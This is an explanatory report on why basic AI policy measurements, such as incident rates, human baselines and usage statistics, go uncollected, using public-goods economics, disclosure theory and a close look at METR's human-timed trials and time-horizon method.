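# Why basic measurements for AI policy go uncollected, and who should fund them

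## What a baseline is and which ones AI policy lacks

AI policy covers the laws, public programmes and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on simple quantities: how often AI systems cause harm, how well people do the tasks that AI systems now attempt, and who uses AI and for what. Often nobody has measured these quantities, or those who have keep the results private. Governments and companies then make decisions without a baseline, a reference measurement for judging later changes or the performance of an AI system.

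Public data cannot show whether AI systems are becoming more harmful or people are simply using them more. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 percent. Those counts appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Even if people reported incidents equally diligently in both years, the change in risk per use depends on how much AI use grew. If use also grew by 55 percent, the risk per use stayed the same. If use doubled, the risk per use fell by about 22 percent, and if use grew by a fifth, it rose by about 29 percent. No public source adds up uses across companies and years, so nobody can tell which of these happened. Partnership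 on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of more than 150 sources on 13 AI developers, similarly found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

### The terms, and the decisions that rest on them

The simplest baseline is an earlier value of the same quantity. For example, the share of a country's adults who used AI in 2024 is a baseline for measuring how far use had spread by 2026.

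Comparing AI with people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, under the same conditions, as an AI system. An example is the share of a set of software faults that experienced programmers fix when they get the same files, tools and hours as a coding model. The conditions matter because programmers who are allowed to search the web will give a different baseline from those who aren't. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, developers should therefore report how many people took the human version of a test, the experts' fields, what resources the participants had, and how their test differed from the model's.

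Some companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a delayed release. These thresholds tend to be defined by human performance, such as whether a model can do what a trained specialist does or raise a beginner to that level, so applying them requires a human baseline. A model's score of 70 percent on a virology test would be alarming if virologists score 40 percent, but much less so if they score 95 percent. Without the virologists' score, the company has to guess whether the model has crossed the threshold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, treats the adequacy of the human comparison as a central question of method for the same reason.

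For harms, the useful figure is an incident rate. It is a fraction:

incident rate = number of harmful events ÷ denominator

The denominator is the number of uses, decisions, hours or miles in which a harm could have occurred. For example, in figures that Stanford HAI reprints, the driverless taxi company Waymo counted 8 injury crashes between its cars and other vehicles at intersections, and estimated that average human drivers would have had 198 over the same miles in the same areas. The miles are the denominator, injury crashes per mile are the incident rate, and the human drivers' record is the human baseline. Waymo supplied these numbers about itself, which is a reason for some caution, but the comparison is possible because the company knows how far its cars have driven.

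Incident-reporting laws, which require companies to notify an authority when something goes seriously wrong, provide a count of incidents but not of how often people use the systems involved. The reports can alert the authority to a particular failure, but without usage figures they aren't enough to decide which kinds of system to inspect first or whether a law has made anything safer. A hundred reports about a tool used a billion times are less worrying than ten reports of the same severity about a tool used ten thousand times.

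Deployment statistics are figures on how many people and organisations use AI systems, how often and for what. One example is the share of hospitals that use AI to write up patient visits. Labour and training policy relies heavily on these statistics. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, and a government considering paying to retrain them would want to know whether AI is the cause. Ray Perrault, who co-chairs the committee that steers Stanford's index, could not say. In Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), the transcript of a public discussion, he noted that companies may instead have hired too many people during the pandemic and now prefer to spend their money on data centres. Figures on which employers had adopted AI, and for which tasks, would help distinguish between these explanations.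 They would still be incomplete because, as Sharat Raghavan, who leads economic research at LinkedIn, pointed out at the same event, showing that AI can do a task does not show that it does the task more productively than a person.

### What the AI Index covers well and where it runs out

Data on AI investment and computing infrastructure are already good. Stanford HAI puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, about 130 percent more than the year before, and counts 28 private funding rounds of more than a billion dollars, against 15 in 2024. Private AI investment has been measured even for North Dakota, at $6 million. Data centres have been counted by country, with 5,427 in the United States, and the computing power behind notable AI models is estimated to have grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Data from capability benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions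 on which developers compare their models, are similarly good because almost every leading developer reports results on the same few.

These series also have gaps. The private investment totals leave out Chinese state funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and training data. Still, the series show which way investment and benchmark scores are moving.

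The same reader would find much less on whether AI systems treat people fairly, protect their privacy or give intelligible reasons for their outputs. Stanford HAI states that the standardised data needed to track progress in these areas does not exist. Its index includes a table of seven recent models and nine tests of safety and responsible behaviour, and most of the cells are empty. Only one model's developer had reported results on more than two of the tests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, observed that the index relies on incident reports instead, which again leaves the denominator missing.

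The empty cells probably exaggerate the gap a little, because the table includes only results that developers chose to announce, and outsiders can run some of the tests themselves. HELM Safety, a Stanford project whose results appear later in the same volume, runs two of the table's nine tests on dozens of models. If a model is publicly available, anyone who can pay to run a test may be able to fill in its blank cell.

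At the Brookings event, the people behind the index named more missing measurements. Perrault would like a count of the people in each country who are competent to develop AI, which he considers more informative than investment totals. He has only fragments of this data and suggested publication counts as a rough substitute. Sha Sajadieh, the lead author, wanted labour-market data covering more years, and said that the best available proxy for data on AI education is still data on computer science. Yolanda Gil, the other co-chair, thinks AI has nothing like the methods that aircraft and medical-device safety engineers use to tell when a complex system is drifting into a dangerous state.

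Stefaan Verhulst, a researcher on data governance, found an omission that the index's compilers had not listed. In *AI Summer, Data Winter* (Data Stewards, 2026), he argued that the index carefully tracks computing power, performance and investment but hardly measures who can access data, at a time when data holders are closing it off.

### Four reasons why a number is missing

A funder can't tell from an empty cell why a measurement is missing. The remedy depends on the cause, so a funder who mistakes the cause can spend a lot of money and still not get the measurement.

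The simplest case is a measurement that nobody has paid for, even though everyone knows what to measure and nobody is hiding the answer. Human baselines are often missing for this reason, since someone has to recruit specialists and pay them for hours or days of work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows for this difficulty. Under its standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, and can include an estimate of the time or cost. A grant to cover the work would fill the gap. The economics of public goods may help explain why such grants are scarce when so many people could use the results.

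AI companies already have other numbers that they withhold, including usage records, the logs of requests and outputs that build up as people use their systems. According to Partnership on AI, companies that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, so neither cost nor confidentiality fully explains why they withhold these records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes in the scoring criteria and in the list of companies, but some of it reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The 13 companies earned about a quarter of the available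 points on usage data, one of their worst results. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the most opaque topics.

A funder can pay for a survey that approximates what a company's logs would show, but the company will release the logs themselves only if it agrees to or a law compels it. Even a law may not make them public. Partnership on AI notes that recent legislation increasingly calls for confidential disclosure, which may give the figures to a regulator but not to anyone else.

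A third obstacle is that people have not agreed on what to count. In Stanford HAI's 2020 interview *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?*, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, asked readers to imagine car makers without a standard for horsepower, one advertising an engine of 100,000 "foxpower" and another an engine of 700,000 "flypower". In the same interview, Perrault wondered whether money for self-driving cars counts as money for AI, since AI makes up a fairly small share of what such a car costs to build. He was still raising the problem at Brookings in 2026, this time with research funding. An American research grant goes mostly to graduate students, with perhaps a summer's pay for the professor, while European academics draw salaries for all twelve months, so the same sum buys different things and the totals are not comparable.

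Adoption figures have the same problem. The same Stanford HAI volume gives the share of Americans who use AI as 28.3 percent, based on Microsoft's automatic usage records, and the share of American adults who use generative AI as 56 percent, based on a survey. Some of the difference must come from method, but "uses AI" also has no settled meaning. It could reasonably mean once ever, once a month or every working day. Fairness is even harder to define, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a diagnostic one. Funding another measurement before people agree on a definition mostly produces another number that disagrees with the rest. Funders can pay for meetings to work out a definition, but they can't make the participants agree.

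Last, a quantity may change so fast that a figure for it is out of date before it is published. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, the best AI systems rose from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent of the human baseline in one year. Wan and colleagues needed a year to produce one edition of their index. Definitions also go out of date. Russell Wald, who directs the Stanford institute, recalled at Brookings that in 2023 and 2024 people in Washington argued at length over how much training computation should bring a model under regulation, and that by 2026 the subject hardly came up.

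More money can shorten a delay by paying for monthly surveys instead of yearly ones, but sometimes the thing to be measured disappears. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems it did not build, had studied how AI tools affect the speed of experienced programmers, which requires some of them to work without the tools. According to Perrault's account at Brookings, METR could not repeat the study because too few programmers would agree to work without AI. Later funding cannot recover what programmers in 2026 would have achieved had they never taken up AI, which is an argument for measuring early, even when the definition of what to measure is still rough.

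Only numbers that lack nothing but money are purely a funding problem. A rough way to sort the others is to ask whether they would still need a company's consent, an agreed definition or a faster method if a donor covered the full cost. Many numbers face more than one of these obstacles. An incident rate for chatbots needs a definition of an incident, a count of uses from company logs, and funding to put the two together. A donor who funds only that last step will get a longer list of incidents but won't be able to tell whether chatbots have become more dangerous or are just used more.

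## The economic theory of why nobody pays

Economists use the theory of public goods to explain how thirty organisations could all fail to pay for a measurement that each of them would use. Public goods are non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally can't both eat the same grain of rice, but they can both enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is non-excludable if its supplier has no practical way to keep out people who haven't paid, as with a streetlight that also lights the neighbour's path.

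A published baseline is both non-rival and non-excludable. Once a university announces that virologists score 40 percent on a test, ministries, newspapers and AI companies can all use the figure, and the university can't charge any of them. While the figure stays in the university's files, it is non-rival but easy to withhold, which makes it what economists call a club good, like a film in a cinema. Goods can move between the two categories. Anyone with a receiver could listen to any radio station until digital technology let broadcasters shut out non-payers. Publishing a measurement moves it the opposite way, from club good to public good, and is hard to reverse.

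### Thirty users and one baseline

The economist Paul Samuelson defined a public good in a passage that Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* reprints. With bread, the amounts that two people eat add up to the total. With a public good, each person's amount equals the total, because everyone gets all of it. To decide whether to produce more, one therefore has to add up what the extra amount is worth to every user. Samuelson's condition for the right amount is

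MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, or what one more unit is worth to them, and n is the number of users. MC is the marginal cost, or the cost of producing one more unit. Ordinary goods fit the same formula. The economist James Buchanan observed in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that your bread is worth nothing to anyone else, so every marginal benefit except yours is zero.

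Suppose a human baseline requires sixty specialists, and recruiting and paying each one costs $50,000, for a total of $3 million. Thirty organisations would each gain $200,000 from the result, or $6 million in total, so the project should go ahead. But an organisation that funded it alone would spend $3 million to gain $200,000, so none does.

Samuelson's condition also determines how many specialists to hire. Suppose the first specialist's results are worth about $5,000 to each organisation, and each further specialist adds a little less because the average is already fairly reliable. By the sixtieth, the added value has fallen to about $1,667 per organisation, or about $50,000 for all thirty. That equals the cost of the sixtieth specialist, so the project should stop there. An organisation deciding alone compares its own $5,000 benefit with the $50,000 cost and doesn't hire even the first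 specialist.

If the thirty organisations split the bill equally, each would pay $100,000 and come out $100,000 ahead. But each would do better still if the others paid. If one dropped out, the others' shares would rise only to about $103,400, and the dropout would keep its full $200,000 benefit. Using a good that others paid for without contributing to it is called free-riding. Up to fourteen organisations could drop out and the remaining sixteen would still gain a little, paying $187,500 each. If more than fourteen dropped out, hoping that others would pay, the rest would no longer gain by paying, and nobody would get a baseline.

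The organisations could avoid this outcome by signing a contract under which nothing happens unless all thirty pay, which would give each a reason to sign. But someone has to find the thirty, draw up the contract and deal with those who hold out for a smaller share. The organiser also can't simply charge each one according to its gain because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people who expect to pay in proportion to how much they want something have a reason to understate it. A government trying to step in has the same difficulty, since it can't observe whether the thirty gains add up to $6 million or $2 million.

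Taxes add a further cost. *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom 1993) states Samuelson's condition for the case where taxes do not distort people's choices, for example by discouraging work. If raising a dollar in tax costs the economy $1.30, the $3 million baseline costs $3.9 million. It is still worth having, though the best version would employ somewhat fewer than sixty specialists.

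### When one company gains enough to pay

Suppose that one of the thirty is a large AI company that would gain $4 million, perhaps because the baseline would let it release a model sooner. The company can pay the whole $3 million and still gain $1 million, so it funds the baseline. The economist Mancur Olson (2008) described this kind of case in *collective action*. Groups with a common interest often fail to act on it, because members benefit whether or not they contribute. But if one member wants the good much more than the rest, that member may provide some of it alone. The others then have no reason to add anything. Olson called the result the "exploitation of the great by the small". Here, the other twenty-nine organisations get $5.8 million of benefits without paying.

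In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries. A powerful state may gain so much from AI safety standards that it develops and enforces them whatever other states do, and the rest of the world may benefit too.

A single payer tends to stop too early. Suppose each specialist is worth twenty times as much to the AI company as to an ordinary user, so the first is worth $100,000 to the company. The company stops hiring at around the forty-fifth specialist, when the value to it has fallen to $50,000. A forty-sixth would be worth about $120,000 to all thirty organisations together, but less than $50,000 to the company and about $2,400 to each of the others. Under Samuelson's condition, the efficient number would now be about seventy-two specialists.

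The company also chooses what to measure. A low human score helps it impress customers, and it can get one by giving the specialists little time and no internet access. If it wants to reassure a regulator that its model is no more dangerous than an expert, a high score is more useful. Either score could be accurate for the test conditions but a poor guide to how specialists do in their normal work.

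The company also doesn't have to publish the baseline. Olson's examples are mostly goods that nobody can withhold, such as a tariff on imported grain, which raises the price for every farmer, including those who paid nothing towards the lobbying. But a company can keep a baseline in its files, where nobody else learns from it. The company earns its $1 million whether or not it publishes, and it receives none of the $5.8 million that others would gain if it did. Blomquist and colleagues note a similar risk with states, which might keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead.

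### Why it is hard to sell a number

A research firm could try to produce the baseline and sell it to the thirty organisations for $150,000 each, or $4.5 million in total. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why this is difficult. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth to them until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. They may offer what similar information has been worth on average, which is too little for an unusually useful baseline. The first buyer can also pass it on at almost no cost. A finding such as "virologists score 40 percent" fits in one sentence, so it is even easier to copy than most inventions.

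Even if the baseline sold for $150,000, an organisation that values it at $50,000 would go without, although giving that organisation a copy would cost nothing. Arrow concluded that existing information should be free apart from the cost of sending it, but a price of zero gives nobody a reason to produce it. Producers also can't be sure of the result before they start. A large corporation with many projects can absorb a disappointing one more easily than a small firm can, which is another reason a big AI company might be the one to produce a baseline.

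People do sell information. Arrow mentions newspapers, and a research firm with a good record can ask clients to pay before they see the results. These arrangements work best when a few clients want an answer about their own business, and less well when the answer is most useful to people who will never be clients.

Arrow also pointed out that firms pick up information as a by-product of their ordinary work. AI companies' usage records are a clear example, so free-riding explains little about why the public can't see the totals. A theory of what companies lose by publishing those figures is more useful.

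### Why silence does not force disclosure

A company that publishes an unfavourable figure can lose customers, be sued and draw regulators' attention, while a rival that has worse results but publishes nothing may look safer. Yet economists have a well-known argument, called unravelling, that companies will publish anyway because people treat silence as bad news.

Suppose ten chatbot companies have from one to ten serious incidents per million uses, with one company at each rate. Customers can't see the rates, so they assume the average, 5.5, for every company. The companies with rates from one to five therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that the silent companies have rates from six to ten, so they assume the new average, eight. Now the companies at six and seven gain by publishing, then the one at eight, and finally the one at nine. Only the worst company is still silent, and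 customers can work out its rate.

Fairly small harm from publishing can stop this process halfway. Suppose the lawsuits and headlines that follow publication hurt a company slightly more than a two-incident increase in the rate customers believe it has. The five best companies still publish, some of them only after others have. Publishing would lower the rate customers assume for the sixth company from eight to six, but that would help it slightly less than the lawsuits and headlines would hurt it. It stays silent, as do the four companies with worse rates.

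Customers must also know that a silent company has the figure. The company may never have counted its incidents, and outsiders can't tell it apart from one that counted and disliked the result. This gives companies a reason not to count. A funder who sees the gap may conclude that nobody could afford the measurement, when the company preferred not to know.

The argument also fails if companies can define the terms. If each one decides what counts as a serious incident, the company with a rate of nine can publish a rate of two. The argument also depends on customers noticing when a company hasn't published its rate, and most people who choose a chatbot probably never think to ask for one. Large business customers and insurers are more likely to ask, so pressure to disclose may work better in those markets.

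The drop in disclosure that Wan and colleagues recorded is hard to reconcile with unravelling. If silence hurt companies, AI21 Labs, for example, would have had little reason to stop publishing figures it had released the year before.

### Short-lived numbers and dull ones

The gain of $200,000 per organisation also depends on how long the baseline stays useful. Suppose a baseline for an existing test is worth $100,000 a year to each of the thirty organisations. If new models make the test too easy after nine months, the baseline is worth $75,000 to each, or $2.25 million in total. That is less than it costs, so even a government that cared only about the public good shouldn't buy it. If the test lasts eighteen months, the total is $4.5 million and the baseline is worth buying immediately. But if the organisations spend the first year arguing over who pays, only $1.5 million of that is left.

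Olson observed that groups that overcome the obstacles to collective action usually take a long time to do so. AI tests rarely stay useful that long. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that AI systems outscored people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, less than eighteen months after its release.

Figures for tracking change over time stay useful for longer. A hospital manager can learn little about 2026 from a 2024 figure for the share of hospitals using AI, but anyone measuring how fast use has grown since 2024 still needs that figure. The fact that data goes out of date quickly is therefore a stronger objection to paying for comparisons with current models than to paying for a regular survey.

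Attention also affects what people measure. Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that both the media and AI developers reward evaluators for dramatic findings about what a model can do. A model that does something alarming in 1 percent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that does it in half of them. Developers can benefit too, because a model that hacks well enough to worry people must be capable. Developers can favour such work by choosing which evaluators get access and which results to feature at a model's release.

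Leicht argues that research on propensities, meaning how often a model misbehaves without being pushed, loses out. His argument seems to apply even more strongly to a count of uses or the fifth edition of a survey, which may produce no surprises. He argues from incentives, without data on what evaluators study, and there are exceptions. For instance, companies readily announce large user totals, which attract attention because they are big and flattering. These totals seldom come with the breakdown by task that a labour ministry would need.

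Leicht also warns that many prominent evaluators share funders with groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. Opponents can use this to dismiss the evaluators' measurements, even though shared funding doesn't make them wrong. So even when charitable money pays for a measurement, people may still dispute whether to trust it.

### Scarce experts in *The Benchmark Ceiling*

Esposito and Zhang apply the theory of public goods to AI benchmarks. They start with a formula for a model's score:

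score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Bias is any consistent error, such as the boost a model gets from training on the questions. Validity is how well the benchmark separates the best models from one another. If validity halves, the random part of the score doubles. A question contributes most to validity when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models. If all of them can answer it, or none can, it doesn't help to rank them. A question also contributes less as developers learn what it contains.

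As models improve, the useful questions are the harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises faster and faster with difficulty. Few people know a field deeply, understand how AI systems fail, and can write a sound test question. They argue that ten thousand weaker question-writers can't replace a hundred excellent ones.

The next step is a version of the free-rider argument. The producer of a benchmark captures only a fraction of its value to society, which the model calls α (alpha), and invests until an extra dollar of spending would earn the producer only a dollar back. If α is 10 percent, the producer stops when an extra dollar would still bring society $10 of benefit. The producer underinvests for any α below one, but how much this matters in practice depends on how far below one α is, and Esposito and Zhang have no measurement of it.

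Data on the scarcity of experts come from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation, and cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25 percent more per hour for this work than in their main jobs, and those with the rarest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50 percent more. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

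These figures support the claim that difficult work costs more, but Micro1 supplies such experts and has a commercial interest in presenting them as scarce and valuable. Part of the premium may also compensate people for irregular work. Even if every specialist in the invented baseline cost 50 percent more, the bill would rise from $3 million to $4.5 million, still below the $6 million that the baseline is worth. On these numbers, the scarcity of experts makes the payment problem worse but doesn't explain it by itself.

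The model also complicates the claim that a benchmark is non-rival, because a developer that trains an AI on the questions makes the benchmark less informative for everyone else. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current questions secret while publishing who runs the benchmark, how they choose experts and how they check for leaks. Only the scores, not the questions, would then be a public good. Human scores on the test are less vulnerable to this problem, because training an AI on the questions doesn't change how well the virologists answer them.

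They also expect companies to influence benchmarks more as the stakes rise. A company that depends on a score for sales or regulatory approval has a reason to push for adding questions that suit its model and removing ones that don't, which it can do without altering any results. This is the same problem as with the $4 million company, and a larger budget for benchmarks would not solve it unless somebody independent chose the questions.

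### A simulated market for AI evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens once a benchmark exists. The simulation has six invented AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Each run lasts forty rounds, each representing a month. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator scores their models, customers switch between companies, and funders and the regulator respond.

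Every model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and carrying out tasks with tools. Each benchmark gives these abilities different weights, which companies have to infer from their scores. Customers have their own weights, and on average they put less weight on reasoning and coding than the benchmarks do, so a company that chases scores will neglect some of what its customers want. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to that benchmark.

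They then compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weights the evaluator withholds. In ten runs where language models made the strategic decisions, keeping the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In fifty runs where the decisions followed fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine.

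The clinical benchmark, for example, mainly tests knowledge. Its simulated private version shifts some of the weight to reasoning, where the companies have invested more, so scores rise even though the models have become no more useful to clinicians. When the researchers gave the private benchmarks the same weights as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

Much of the result therefore comes from the assumption that private benchmarks weight abilities differently from public ones. Dave and colleagues acknowledge this and present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not forecasts. The details also depend on the set-up. When the initial set of benchmarks included one on specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the rule-based runs. When the researchers counted only customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides.

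In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on who pays, the evaluator sells companies extra attempts at its benchmarks and early access to new ones. Companies can then submit several versions of a model and keep the best score. Dave and colleagues cite Meta as a precedent, because it privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. In both of the simulated runs with language models, the sales slightly widened the gap between scores and satisfaction. Two runs can suggest the direction of this effect but not its size. Their results also differed from the rule-based version's on whether the sales made the market more or less concentrated.

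The main simulation can't test the theory of why nobody pays, because its evaluator releases new benchmarks on a fixed schedule and never has to raise money. Dave and colleagues state as a premise that evaluators typically don't earn in proportion to the value they create. The simulation does give a reason to doubt that funding alone is enough, because even a plentiful supply of benchmarks can steer companies away from what their customers need.

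### What people publish for free

Taken literally, the theory predicts far less free information than there is. Academics have published most of the well-known AI benchmarks for free, and companies release studies of how people use their products. Dave and colleagues put the code for their simulation online. Funders of the work include the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the MacArthur Foundation, Good Ventures and Schmidt Sciences, none of which will earn anything from it.

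Selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed, explain some of this. Professional associations, for example, offer insurance and publications only to members. A researcher who publishes a popular benchmark gets citations and job offers that free-riders don't get. A company that publishes one gets publicity, recruits and perhaps some influence over how regulators see its industry. Charities, by contrast, exist to pay for things that benefit other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists' experiments also challenge the standard theory to some extent.

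These rewards favour new or flattering measurements. A new benchmark earns more citations than another run of an old one, and a company gains more from a study that shows customers saving time than from one that shows them making mistakes. Voluntary publication can therefore produce a lot of data but still leave out routine or embarrassing figures.

Public money may achieve less when it pays for a measurement that someone else would have funded. If a charity was about to spend $3 million on a baseline and a government pays first, the public gets the same baseline it would have had anyway. The charity may spend its money on another measurement, or on something else entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that once a government supplies a good for free, private firms may have no reason to develop ways of charging for it. A free official survey of AI use could, for example,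 put a seller of similar data out of business. This displacement should be greatest for prominent capability tests, which already attract donors and companies, and smallest for routine counts that nobody else wants to fund.

### Which baselines the theory expects to be missing

The theory predicts different outcomes for different baselines. A human baseline for specialist work requires new spending and helps many organisations a little, so the theory predicts that often nobody will produce one. A developer that needs one to release or sell a model will pay for it, but is then likely to choose the conditions. The denominator for chatbot incidents, the number of uses, should already exist because companies log uses anyway. But they have reasons to withhold it, since it would show competitors the size of their business and let outsiders calculate an incident rate. Counts of publicly reported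 incidents should be easier to find, because outsiders can compile them from news reports without permission.

This roughly matches Stanford HAI's finding that capability scores were plentiful while the table of safety results was mostly empty. The match is weak evidence, because other explanations predict the same table. Some cells may be empty for lack of an agreed definition, which the theory of public goods doesn't address. The theory also allows for so many motives that it can explain almost any gap after the fact, by attributing what companies publish to publicity and what they don't to cost.

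The theory also can't show that a particular missing baseline is worth its price. An outsider can't tell whether it is missing because thirty users are each waiting for the others to pay or because the thirty together would gain less than it costs. The $200,000 gain in the example was an assumption, and Esposito and Zhang list the equivalent figure for real benchmarks, the value to society of one more difficult question, among the things nobody has yet measured.

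## Timed trials of people on the tasks given to AI

AI companies accumulate usage records automatically, but to get a human baseline, someone has to find suitable people and pay them to do the tasks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known trials of this kind. For its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, people made more than 800 timed attempts at software tasks, which took 2,529 hours, or about three hours each. METR got human times for 148 of its 169 tasks, and researchers estimated how long a person would need for the other 21.

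### How METR times people

The organisers first choose tasks. METR's are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a few seconds. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes one that takes about eight hours, which is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. Another, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the software that steers a four-wheeled robot. A person must be able to do each task without background knowledge of a project, and a computer must be able to check the answer. These rules make the comparison fair, but they exclude much of what programmers do at work, such as finding out what a client wants.

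The next step is to recruit people with the right skills. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its contractors are professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A less skilled group would take longer, which would make the tasks look harder and the AI systems that solve them look more capable.

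People and AI systems should get the same instructions and tools. METR generally does this, but not all of its human times come from people working unaided. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent attempt to apply METR's approach to a different benchmark, notes that people could use language models on the tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. This would tend to shorten their times.

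Pay also affects the results. METR pays at least $50 an hour and asks people to finish as fast as they can. An hourly wage alone gives people no financial reason to hurry, or to persist with a hard problem when they could move on to an easier one. A bonus for fast, correct answers helps with both, though it may also encourage people to avoid tasks they expect to fail.

When several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean suits times that differ by ratios, and it keeps one very slow person from dominating the result.

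METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, leaving out failures. If one programmer finishes a task in four hours, another finishes in nine, and two more give up after ten, the recorded length is six hours, even though half of the programmers hadn't finished after ten. If nobody finishes or attempts a task, METR uses an estimate, or the time someone took when checking that the task worked.

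Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical recruit. But METR thinks its times still overestimate how long professionals would take in their own jobs, because contractors start without knowing the project. It suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who has worked on the same code for years.

### From human times to a time horizon

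METR uses these times to calculate an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the system completes half the time. The AI system attempts each task several times, and a computer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

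Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the AI system's time horizon, and β (beta) sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task from a large group of similar ones. If t equals h, the fraction in brackets is one and the probability of success is 50 percent.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. The predicted success rate is about 82 percent on a one-hour task, 60 percent on a six-hour task and 40 percent on a 24-hour task. On the same curve, the 80 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed four times out of five, is only about 70 minutes. A company that needs reliable work would learn more from that figure than from the 12 hours.

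A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. METR counts the AI's failures but leaves out the humans', so a 50 percent success rate doesn't mean that the AI is less reliable than the people in the trial.

The time a task takes people is also a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that took people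 two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with human time. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Longer tasks in the November 2026 update

METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to set an upper limit for the curve, and it began to run out of them in early 2026. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the original tasks had taken contractors eight hours or less. Even the enlarged set of about 230 contained none longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counted 19 tasks of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra added that long tasks were more likely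 than short ones to have human times that were guessed rather than measured. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

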